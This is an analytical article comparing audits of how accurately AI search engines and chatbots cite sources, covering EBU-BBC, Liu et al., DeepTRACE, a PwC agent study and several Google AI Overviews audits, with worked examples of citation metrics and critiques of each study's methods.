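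The ratings involve judgement, and the broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want AI companies to credit them and ask permission before using their work. That may have made them stricter about missing credit than an ordinary reader would be. Their interest is less likely to explain the differences between assistants, since the same organisations rated all four. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* notes that Perplexity advertises 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its deep research modes, but that figure does not cover sourcing.

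The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a limited comparison over six months. The share of answers to BBC questions with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant sourcing problem fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot, and to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT and Perplexity. It stayed at about 47% for Gemini, although almost all of Gemini's answers to the BBC now included a direct link. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, and it changed some of the questions. The products' actual improvement may therefore be larger or smaller than these figures.

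No one appears to have repeated the EBU study by early December 2026, and the old figures remain in use. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, with its original date, when reporting the broadcasters' call for AI companies to be held accountable for accuracy. By then, Google had moved from the Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3.5.

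Newer tests cover some of the same ground but do not measure sourcing separately. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only bias or poor sources, but the combined figure does not show how many involved each.

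The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate but that the models were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Asking repeatedly addresses a weakness of the Tow Center's test, which recorded only one response to each query, but 22 questions are too few to show how often users will encounter a bad citation.

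## Whether the cited page supports the statement

A citation can link to a real page on the right subject and still not support the sentence it follows. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives an example in which an AI search engine wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, and cited NASA. But the NASA page was about the first time researchers had used Webb to confirm that an exoplanet exists. A reader who knew little about astronomy would have had little reason to doubt a claim that cited NASA.

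A tester has to compare each statement with the page it cites to catch such errors. Testers summarise these comparisons using different measures, and the same answer can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures of support

Suppose an answer about the Pellow Island ferry makes four statements and lists three sources: the ferry company's timetable (A), the company's page about dogs (B) and the harbour's website (C). The tester records which sources support each statement and which ones the answer cites for it.

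| Statement | Sources that support it | Sources the answer cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The crossing takes 40 minutes | A | A |
| 2. Dogs travel free | B | C |
| 3. The ferry has a café | None | B |
| 4. The last boat back leaves at 5 p.m. | A and C | A and C |

The answer contains five citations. Three are correct: A for the crossing time, and A and C for the last boat.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
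|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | Correct citations ÷ all citations | 3/5 = 60% |
| Citation recall | Statements that their own citations fully support ÷ statements that need evidence | 2/4 = 50% |
| Unsupported statements | Statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/4 = 25% |
| Citation thoroughness | Correct citations ÷ all pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it | 3/4 = 75% |

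The statement about dogs shows how recall differs from the share of unsupported statements. It doesn't count as unsupported, because the company's page about dogs supports it. But it fails on recall because the answer links it to the harbour's website instead, and a reader would have to open the other links to find the evidence. No listed page mentions a café, although the ferry may well have one.

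A tester needs to measure both precision and recall. Precision covers only the citations an answer contains. If the engine deleted its two wrong links but kept the same list of sources, precision would rise to 100% and the other three results would not change. An engine could also raise its recall by citing every page for every sentence, but this would lower its precision.

Thoroughness matters less to a reader. If five listed pages give the crossing time and the answer cites one of them, thoroughness is 20%, but the reader has all the evidence they need.

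Testers also differ on partial support. Suppose the sentence "The crossing takes 40 minutes and dogs travel free" cites the timetable and the page about dogs, each of which supports half of it. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct, because together the pages support the whole sentence. The LLM judge in Venkit and colleagues' audits rates each page separately as full, partial or no support. The researchers then reduce these ratings to yes or no, without explaining how they treat "partial". If it counts as no, both citations count as wrong.

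### Human graders, 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four engines: Bing Chat, Perplexity, YouChat and NeevaAI, which showed its answers on a conventional results page. The questions included past Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, debate topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither provided inline citations at the time.

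Thirty-four people graded the answers after passing a qualifying test. They also rated how useful each answer seemed.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

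YouChat came last on both citation measures. Its precision was about nine points below Perplexity's, but its recall was far worse. Its citations fully supported only one statement in nine, mainly because it often gave no citation at all. You.com had launched YouChat three months earlier, claiming that citations made the model more accurate.

The other three engines were closer than they appear in the table, because Bing Chat's high precision made up for its lower recall. Liu and colleagues combine the two measures by taking the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is about 71% for Bing Chat and Perplexity, 70% for NeevaAI and 19% for YouChat. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, while the others answered almost all.

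The engines with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, although it is based on only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copy more from the pages they cite. A copied sentence nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, which it cited accurately but which were of little use as an answer. Of the four engines, Bing Chat also stayed closest to the wording of its sources.

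The type of question also affected the scores. Average recall was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer, but 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which few web pages answer directly. Audits of the same product will therefore tend to report worse citations when they use difficult, open-ended questions than when they use simple factual ones.

Human graders do not always agree either. Three people graded each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed on at least 82% of judgments. That level of agreement is high enough to show that YouChat's recall was very poor in early 2023, but too low to show whether Perplexity or NeevaAI did better.

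### Three engines in 2024

The next audit to include you.com, *Search Engines in an AI Era*, used a language model as the judge. Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through you.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity, and their results describe the products as of August 2024. The questions came from a study in which 21 people with research experience tried the engines. There were 135 specialist questions, such as which models matter most in computational hydrology, and 168 debate questions that favoured one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

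A program collected each answer and its sources. OpenAI's GPT-4o then split the answer into statements and checked every statement against every listed source.

| Engine | Citation precision | Unsupported statements | Citation thoroughness | Citations per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 68.3% | 30.8% | 24.4% | 0.4 |
| Bing Chat | 65.8% | 23.1% | 20.5% | 0.4 |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 31.6% | 23.0% | 0.5 |

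About two-thirds of You.com's and Bing Chat's citations were correct, compared with just under half of Perplexity's. You.com's lead over Bing Chat is too small to mean much, given how often the judge disagreed with people, but Perplexity's deficit of at least 17 points is harder to dismiss.

Venkit and colleagues found that the engines often cited the wrong source even when another listed source supported the statement. The table also gives a rough upper limit on recall, which the study did not report. You.com made about 0.4 citations per statement, and 68% were correct, which gives about 27 correct citations per 100 statements. Even if each one supported a different statement, and even if the count of statements leaves out introductions and other filler, recall could not have been much above a third. The same calculation gives similar limits for Bing Chat and Perplexity. The listed sources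 supported roughly 70 to 75% of the relevant statements, but the engines cited a supporting source for far fewer.

Bing Chat's lower share of unsupported statements is probably partly due to its longer source lists, since an extra source can support a statement even if the answer doesn't link to it there. Bing Chat listed four sources per answer on average, compared with about three and a half for the others. It never cited 36% of the sources it listed, while You.com cited nearly all of its sources.

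The people in the study seldom checked the sources that AI search engines cited. They clicked on about one per question, compared with almost four in Google Search. When a question agreed with their own opinion, they clicked on 0.5 sources on average, against 1.7 when it did not. Wrong citations are therefore most likely to go unnoticed when the answer matches what readers already believe.

### Deep research in 2025

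*DeepTRACE* reports the share of correct citations in you.com's deep research mode, which the paper calls YouChat. You.com's own tests of the mode did not include this figure. Venkit and colleagues used the same 303 questions as in 2024 and reported results as of 27 August 2025. They later presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

| Product and mode | Citation precision | Unsupported statements | Citation thoroughness | Citations per statement |
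|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 83.5% | 0.8 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 13.2% | 0.3 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 9.1% | 0.2 |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 27.1% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 0.4 |

YouChat came second on precision, ten points ahead of Copilot. Precision depended more on the mode than on the company. GPT-5 had the highest precision in deep research and the lowest in ordinary search, so a product's score in one mode is a poor guide to its score in another.

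YouChat's two main results seem to contradict each other, since 72.3% of its citations are correct but 74.6% of its statements have no support in any listed source.

Citation precision is the percentage of citations that are correct, while the other figure is the percentage of statements that are unsupported. Suppose a report makes four statements. It gives four citations for the first, three of them correct, and none for the other three statements, which no listed source supports. Its citation precision is 75%, and 75% of its statements are unsupported.

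YouChat's averages fit this pattern. On average, a report contained about 53 statements and 42 citations, of which about 30 were correct and 12 wrong. The judge classed about 24 of the statements as relevant to the question, and no listed source supported about 18 of those. Any citation attached to an unsupported statement is wrong, so with only 12 wrong citations, at least six of the 18 statements must on average have had no citation at all. Precision does not count uncited statements. The correct citations belonged to the six or so remaining relevant statements, often several to each, or to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

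YouChat scored high on thoroughness because, although its listed sources supported few of its statements, it usually cited them where they did. It listed about 57 sources per report but cited only a third of them. A reader who judged a report by the length of its source list would have greatly overestimated how much of the text those sources supported.

The 72.3% is more useful to someone who clicks on a link in a YouChat report, and the 74.6% to someone who reads the whole report and assumes that its sources cover all of it. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, and some may be the model's own conclusions from several pages, so the 74.6% is not an error rate.

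### How far to trust the 2025 figures

The judge is the most obvious weakness. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the human checkers. If the judge and the checkers each found support in half of the cases they compared, that would mean they agreed about 81% of the time. Liu and colleagues' human graders agreed with one another at close to that rate, so the judge may not be much worse than an ordinary grader.

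An error rate of that size still distorts the scores. A judge that was wrong at random in 19% of cases would give 81% to an engine whose citations all supported its statements, and 19% to an engine whose citations never did. It would also shrink the gaps between products by more than a third, so YouChat might really trail GPT-5 by 11 points instead of seven. If the errors fell mainly on one product, they could change the ranking. GPT-5's first place is also slightly less certain because GPT-5 was the default judge, and a judge may rate text from its own model more highly.

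The 0.62 also may not apply to this judge at all. The 2024 study reported the same correlation, the same 100 human checks and the same total of about 80,000 automated ones, with GPT-4o as the judge. *DeepTRACE* covers much longer reports, so checking every statement against every source for the six settings in the table would take roughly two million checks. Its appendix also names GPT-4, not GPT-5, as the model compared with people. Venkit and colleagues probably carried the validation over from 2024, in which case the accuracy of the newer judge is unknown. In a later version of the paper, they say they interpret the results descriptively and do not treat the judge's output as ground truth.

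Some of the published figures also conflict:

- **Gemini's precision** is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text, which calls it "problematic", a label that the paper reserves for scores below 50%. Gemini is last of the five research modes either way.
- **GPT-5's unsupported statements** are suspicious in both modes. In deep research, 87.5% of statements were relevant and 12.5% of the relevant ones were unsupported. In ordinary search, the figures were 41.1% and 58.9%. Each pair adds up to exactly 100%, although the two measures have no reason to do so. This could be a coincidence, but an error in calculation or copying seems more likely.
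- **Perplexity's results** are hard to reconcile. If about 58% of its six citations per report were correct, and these made up only 9.1% of all the correct citations it could have given, its sources must have supported at least five statements in a typical report. But if 97.5% of its 30 or so statements were unsupported, its sources supported fewer than one. Both could be true if most of the supported statements were ones that the judge considered irrelevant, or if a few unusual reports skewed the averages.

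*DeepTRACE* probably reused the 2024 study's answers for ordinary search in You.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity, so its results for them don't provide a second measurement. Several averages are the same in both papers, including 18.8 statements per Perplexity answer and 4.0 sources per Bing Chat answer. A new test after a year of product changes would be unlikely to match these numbers to the decimal point. However, the lowest precision fell from 49% to 40% and the highest share of unsupported statements rose from 32% to 47%, which *DeepTRACE* doesn't explain.

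Another uncertainty is that the audit excluded about 15% of sources because they were behind a paywall or returned an error. Rao and colleagues point out that measures of support overestimate reliability if they ignore invented addresses. If 15% of YouChat's citations led to excluded pages and all of those citations were wrong, its precision would fall from 72.3% to about 61%. This is the worst case, since a paywalled article may well support the statement.

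None of these problems is a clear reason to think that YouChat's precision was much lower than its rivals'. The ten-point lead over Copilot is fair evidence that you.com's research mode cited sources relatively accurately in August 2025. The evidence on unsupported statements is much weaker, because three of the six figures look doubtful. The ranking could also change with other questions and methods. *DeepResearch Bench*, for example, put Perplexity ahead of OpenAI.

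### Working links to relevant pages, 2026

No 2026 audit appears to compare you.com's citations with those of its rivals. Apart from tests of Google's AI Overviews alone, the two main 2026 studies of whether cited pages support the statements cover other companies. One of these two studies tests models instead of finished products.

For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues built their own research agent at the accounting firm PwC and ran it with 14 models. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the statement, and whether the page supported the facts in the statement. An LLM judged the last two. The table shows some of the results.

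| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Almost all the links worked, and most led to a page on the right topic, but the page often did not contain the facts it was cited for. A reader who opened the link and read only the headline would therefore miss most of the faults.

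Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. But the sample may be too small to show a real decline. Although the paper mentions 130 questions, each model's score probably reflects about 30. The 14 models' rates of successfully producing a cited report all correspond to whole numbers out of 30, and some of them, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions.

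The method may also make the citations look worse than they are. When a citation followed several uncited sentences, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all of them. If an agent described the crossing time, the café and the rules on dogs, then linked to the page about dogs, the link would count as one success and two failures. A human reader might reasonably assume that it covered only the last sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand while adjusting it, but they do not report how often the judge's verdicts were correct.

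They also varied how many times the agent could use its search tools. More searching went with less accurate citations:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but a longer search may also produce a longer report with more ambitious claims and more sentences per citation, which their counting rule would penalise. The researchers did not separate these causes.

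The result also does not show that deep research modes cite badly. In the 2025 audit, GPT-5 cited far more accurately in deep research than in ordinary search. OpenAI designed that mode for long reports, whereas the PwC agent was a general model with a search tool and formatting instructions. More searching may do less harm in a system designed for it.

In the other 2026 study, which examined real products, Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek supported it only 30 to 46% of the time. This measure is closer to recall than to precision, because a claim without a citation also counts against the product. A product can therefore score poorly even if nearly all its links are correct. In the donated conversations, Grok cited fewer than one page per answer on average, so many of its claims failed because they had no citation.

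The automated verdicts matched human ones in 93% of the cases that Amani and colleagues sampled. But to protect the donors' privacy, they had a small model from each company grade that company's answers, so differences between the four products may partly reflect differences between the four graders.

A misplaced citation was a weak sign that a claim was false. In ChatGPT's answers, claims with a correctly placed citation scored 3.47 out of 5 for factuality. Claims that only another cited page supported scored 3.35, and those that only an uncited search result supported scored 3.33. These differences are small, so misplaced links mostly waste the reader's time. Claims that none of the retrieved pages supported scored only 2.84 and deserve suspicion.

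*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of whether AI search engines cite AI-written pages, collected 2,848 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini on politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer and the other three between 7.3 and 8.4, but 8.8% of all answers had no citations in the text. An answer without citations has a recall of zero but doesn't affect precision, the share of citations that are correct, so a product could improve its precision by leaving out links whenever its evidence was weak.

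The audits that include you.com used only one answer per question from each product. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that research on citation quality generally ignores how cited sources vary between repeated runs. Random variation should largely even out over hundreds of questions, so it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as YouChat's 2023 recall gap. It matters more for small gaps and small samples, such as the 30 or so questions behind each score in the PwC study.

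## Why audits of Google's AI Overviews report different support rates

Two 2026 audits checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support the text, with very different results. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements they could check were supported and 43.3% were not.

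The researchers asked different kinds of questions and used different rules for what counts as support, so the gap between their rates does not show that Overviews got worse between spring and autumn.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Questions | Trending searches on 19 topics | Health questions from a chatbot benchmark |
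| Searches with an Overview | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| Unit | Single facts, about 13 per Overview | Paragraphs or bullet points, about seven per Overview |
| Pages that can supply support | Any page the Overview cites | Only the pages attached to the statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi-8B classifier |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% (interval 31.4 to 54.7%) |

### What the two figures include

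Xu and colleagues found that no cited page addressed 7.0% of the claims, such as a statement that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival. Another 4.1% conflicted with at least one source. For example, an Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The 4.1% includes 1.4% where the sources disagreed with each other, so the Overview may have been right in those cases.

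Agnoli and colleagues' 56.7% covers only half of the text in their Overviews. They sorted all 24,060 statements as follows:

| Type of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, and HallOumi found support | 23.8% |
| Cited, and HallOumi found no support | 26.8% |
| Cited, but an unreadable page left the result open | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |

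The support rate comes from the first two rows, after correcting for the judge's errors. If the uncited factual statements also counted as failures, the rate would drop to about 40%, which is close to citation recall.

Some of the uncited statements came from the 9.4% of Overviews that had no sources. These were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). By contrast, every Overview that Xu and colleagues collected cited at least one page. The share of answers with sources seems to depend heavily on the subject. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found references in 92% of Google's AI answers to ordinary queries but in only 50% of those about Covid.

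### Harder questions

Trending searches are often just a name or two words. Agnoli and colleagues used longer queries, of a kind few people type into Google. They took the questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test made up of realistic health conversations. Half had more than 30 words, and for more than a third, the researchers joined the user's messages from a longer conversation into a single query.

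Question length explains little of the gap, however. When Agnoli and colleagues kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer, the uncorrected support rate rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. Complexity had a slightly larger effect, with a rate of 52.2% for questions that physicians thought needed the fewest points in a good answer and 46.3% for those they thought needed the most.

The topic doesn't explain the gap either, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the highest rate of any topic. But their sample had only 74 health Overviews, and a trending health search may be about a news story that many pages report in the same words. Even the simplest HealthBench question may be harder to source than such a story.

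Google may also have raised the support rate in the spring audit by choosing when to show an Overview, since it showed one for so few of the queries. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found 157 Overviews that Google had written but hidden, still readable in the results page's code. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones.

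### Any cited page, or only the attached one

The earlier ferry answer cited the harbour's website for the claim that dogs travel free, but only another page cited in the answer supported that claim. Xu and colleagues gave their judge every cited page at once, so they would count the claim as supported. Agnoli and colleagues would count it as unsupported because they wanted to know whether Google's citation supported the statement beside it.

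Neither team tried both rules on the same Overviews, but older evidence from other products suggests that the choice of rule matters a great deal. In Venkit and colleagues' 2024 audit of you.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity, the listed sources supported roughly 70 to 75% of relevant statements, but the engines attached a supporting source to at most slightly more than a third of them. If Google misplaces links even half as often, the choice of rule alone could account for much of the difference in reported support rates.

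### Facts, paragraphs and advice

A longer statement has more claims that could lack support. Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and had HallOumi check it sentence by sentence. A sentence passed if a single passage on a cited page supported it, and the statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did.

These rules are lenient towards paragraphs but strict towards sentences. For example, the sentence "The crossing takes 40 minutes, dogs travel free and there is a café" might link to the timetable and the page about dogs, but to no source for the café. Xu and colleagues would split it into three claims and find two supported, while HallOumi would probably reject the whole sentence. If each fact independently had an 89% chance of support, as in the spring audit, a three-fact sentence would have about a 70% chance of being fully supported.

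The audits also treat advice differently. Xu and colleagues told their model to leave out instructions and recommendations when it extracted claims, because these are hard to call true or false. Health answers contain many of them. Agnoli and colleagues' example of an unsupported statement is an instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages gave and which Xu and colleagues' audit would have skipped.

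The model also missed some ordinary facts that it should have extracted. People who checked 100 Overviews found 273 of these, about one in six facts. If the missed facts were unsupported more often than the extracted ones, the 11.0% is too low, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether the missed facts had support.

### How strict the judge is

Oumi released this version of HallOumi, a small model, in March 2025. Oumi reports that a sister model scored 77.2% on a test of spotting unsupported claims. Agnoli and colleagues ran a compressed form of HallOumi on one consumer graphics card, then compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 statements.

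HallOumi was too strict. People found support for 67 of the statements, and HallOumi accepted 51 of those (76.1%). It correctly rejected 30 of the other 33 (90.9%). A standard formula uses these two rates to estimate what people would have found in the full set:

(observed rate + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ 0.670 ≈ 56.7%

The correction added almost ten points. The interval around the result, 45.3 to 68.6%, is wide because the human sample was small. Only one person checked each statement, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

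Xu and colleagues' judge appears more reliable, as it matched the human label on 98 of 100 verdicts. But it was too generous in both errors, and it had found support in only 40 of the 100 verdicts. If both errors concerned claims that actually had no support, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%. The check on omitted claims is also hard to interpret, because the human checkers worked from the pages that the judge had matched to each claim, and the judge was told to list no pages for omitted claims. Xu and colleagues do not explain what the checkers read in those cases.

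Changing only the judge moved the share of unsupported claims by about 18 points in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, Reddit Answers. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, found no support for 28.8% of 2,000 claims, while a general-purpose LLM found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both. Neither result is clearly right, and Reddit Answers is not a Google product. HallOumi is more similar to MiniCheck, and Grok to the general-purpose LLM. Webb's figure for Oumi's own test, 67% of claims supported, lies between the results of the two AI Overviews audits and came from a newer HallOumi model.

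### Pages that the researchers could not read

Xu and colleagues did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which accounted for 14.2% of the links. If the evidence for a claim was in a YouTube video, their judge marked the claim as unsupported. More than half of the claims marked as omitted or contradicted came from Overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is extreme, but some reduction is likely.

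Pages that change by the hour caused a similar problem. The support rate for the "climate" topic was only 48.2%, mostly because people had searched for the weather. By the time the researchers saved the cited forecast, the temperature on the page often differed from the one in the Overview.

Agnoli and colleagues handled unreadable pages differently. If a readable page supported the statement, they counted it as supported. If none did and another attached page was unreadable, they excluded the statement, so a statement with an unreadable page could never count as unsupported. If all the excluded statements lacked support, the corrected rate would fall from 56.7% to about 47%. If all of them had support, it would rise to about 64%.

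Unreadable pages made the spring result look worse, so they can't explain why it was so much better. The rule about attached pages, the size of the statements, and questions that are harder to source probably explain more of the difference. Nobody has applied both methods to the same Overviews, so the number of points each factor contributes is unknown.

The 89% figure is a fair guide to whether a fact in an Overview about a trending topic appears somewhere in its sources. For someone who reads a paragraph of health advice and opens the link beside it, the 57% figure is a better guide.

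### From single claims to whole Overviews

The share of Overviews that are fully supported depends on how the unsupported claims are distributed. For example, if 100 Overviews contain 13 claims each and 11% of the 1,300 claims lack support, there are 143 unsupported claims. If these are spread evenly, every Overview has at least one, so none is fully supported. But if they fill 11 Overviews, the other 89 are fully supported. The claim-level support rate is 89% in both cases.

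If unsupported claims occurred independently of one another, the chance that all 13 claims had support would be 0.89^13, or about 22%. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of Overviews were fully supported, almost twice that share.

Part of the difference arises because Overviews vary in length, and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. If half had five claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but with independent errors, 32% would be fully supported.

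Errors also cluster because they share causes. When a forecast page changes, the Overview's temperature, wind speed and chance of rain all stop matching it. If the main source is a video that the judge can't read, every claim based on it fails. Claims also fail together when the search returns poor pages and the model fills in the rest from its training. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did. If errors were independent, an Overview of average length would almost never have so few supported claims.

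Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, but 58% of Overviews in the same data contained an unsupported claim. The typical failure is small, since the median Overview had support for 93.3% of its claims. Reports that mix rates per claim with rates per Overview are misleading. Oumi's finding that only 39% of Overviews were correct and fully supported is comparable to the 41.9% of Overviews that were fully supported in Xu and colleagues' data, not to their 89%.

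Agnoli and colleagues do not report the share of Overviews in which every statement was supported. Overviews had three or four checkable statements on average, so if errors were independent, that share would be only about 10 to 18%. The real share is probably higher, for the same reasons as in the spring audit.

### Are the sources better than ordinary search results?

The audits also seem to disagree about source quality. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using published credibility ratings. Reuters scored 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues, however, found that the health pages cited in Overviews were slightly weaker than Google's top five results.

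Most of the disagreement disappears when the comparison is the same. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with only the highest-ranked links for each query:

| First-page links included | Average for Overview sources | Average for first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

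Overviews do slightly worse than the top five results, as they did in the health audit. They do much better than the whole first page, partly because half of all first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14.2% of Overview links. Overviews would therefore offer more credible sources to someone who otherwise reads the whole page, but not to someone who reads only the first few results.

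The ratings also cover only 60.4% of the Overview links and 48.6% of the other links, and they apply to whole websites rather than the pages that Google cited.

Aral and colleagues had earlier found the opposite of the whole-page result. They ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources and more unreliable ones than traditional search. Xu and colleagues suggest that the broad categories in that study hid differences between websites. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Xu and colleagues' result held when they switched to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the organisation whose ratings Aral and colleagues had used. Differences in the studies' dates and queries probably matter more. Xu and colleagues found no clear difference between Overviews and ordinary results on another measure, which rates news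 sites by how they link to one another.

In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues checked each page for signs of transparency, such as a named author with credentials, a date, references and a funding statement. The top five results did slightly better than the pages cited in Overviews on four of the six criteria. The largest gap was in authority, which required a credentialed author or reviewer, or a government or academic publisher. On average, 59% of the pages an Overview cited met that criterion, compared with 64% of the top five. Because the criteria measure transparency, a page can meet all of them and still contain bad advice.

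The mix of publishers changed more noticeably. The Cleveland Clinic, an American academic hospital, supplied 8.0% of the top-five results but 4.7% of the Overviews' citations. The share from Britain's National Health Service fell from 3.1% to 1.5%, while the shares from the commercial sites WebMD and Healthline rose slightly. The US National Institutes of Health came first in both lists, with about 12%. Some dilution is expected, because Overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average, and a list that goes beyond Google's top five results will probably include weaker sources. More surprisingly, Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top-five pages.

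Hu and colleagues tested 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025 and rated nearly half of the sources in Overviews and featured snippets as low or medium credibility. The "medium" group includes Wikipedia, charities and commercial health magazines, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Health websites appeared more often in Overviews than in the ordinary results.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources was largely unrelated to whether those sources backed its claims, so citing more credible sources would not necessarily raise the support rate.

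### How the Overviews scored with physicians' criteria

Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each HealthBench question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to mark 3,474 Overviews against a total of 41,180 such criteria.

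The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, which are the points an answer would earn by including everything the physicians wanted. If 20 points are available and an answer earns 12 but loses eight for one dangerous recommendation, it scores four out of 20, or 20%. The 38.2% is therefore not the percentage of answers that were correct.

AI Overviews lost most of their points for leaving things out. Even on the accuracy criteria, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and incorrect statements for 11%. Overviews scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. They averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written the criteria for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer. A short summary will lose many points under such criteria even if everything in it is correct.

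The other result, that 22.2% of Overviews contained a harmful or inaccurate claim, uses a different denominator, the 2,065 Overviews for which the physicians had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid. About 458 of these made such a claim, which is about 13% of all 3,474 Overviews. Neither percentage is the overall error rate, because an Overview could also make a mistake that no physician had anticipated. Mistakes may also be easier to make on the questions for which physicians named a claim to avoid.

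The rate varied with the kind of question. It was 35.4% for questions that tested whether answers were detailed enough, and 13.0% for possible emergencies. Overviews advised seeking care with suitable urgency for 94.9% of the 413 emergency questions, but failed to do so for about 21.

Overviews did better on a more general criterion. Of the 861 graded on whether the answer was free of factual errors, 93.4% passed. But among those that passed and whose grading scheme also named a claim to avoid, 28% made such a claim. The 93.4% is probably too high, because graders find more errors when they have a specific one to look for than when they have only a general instruction.

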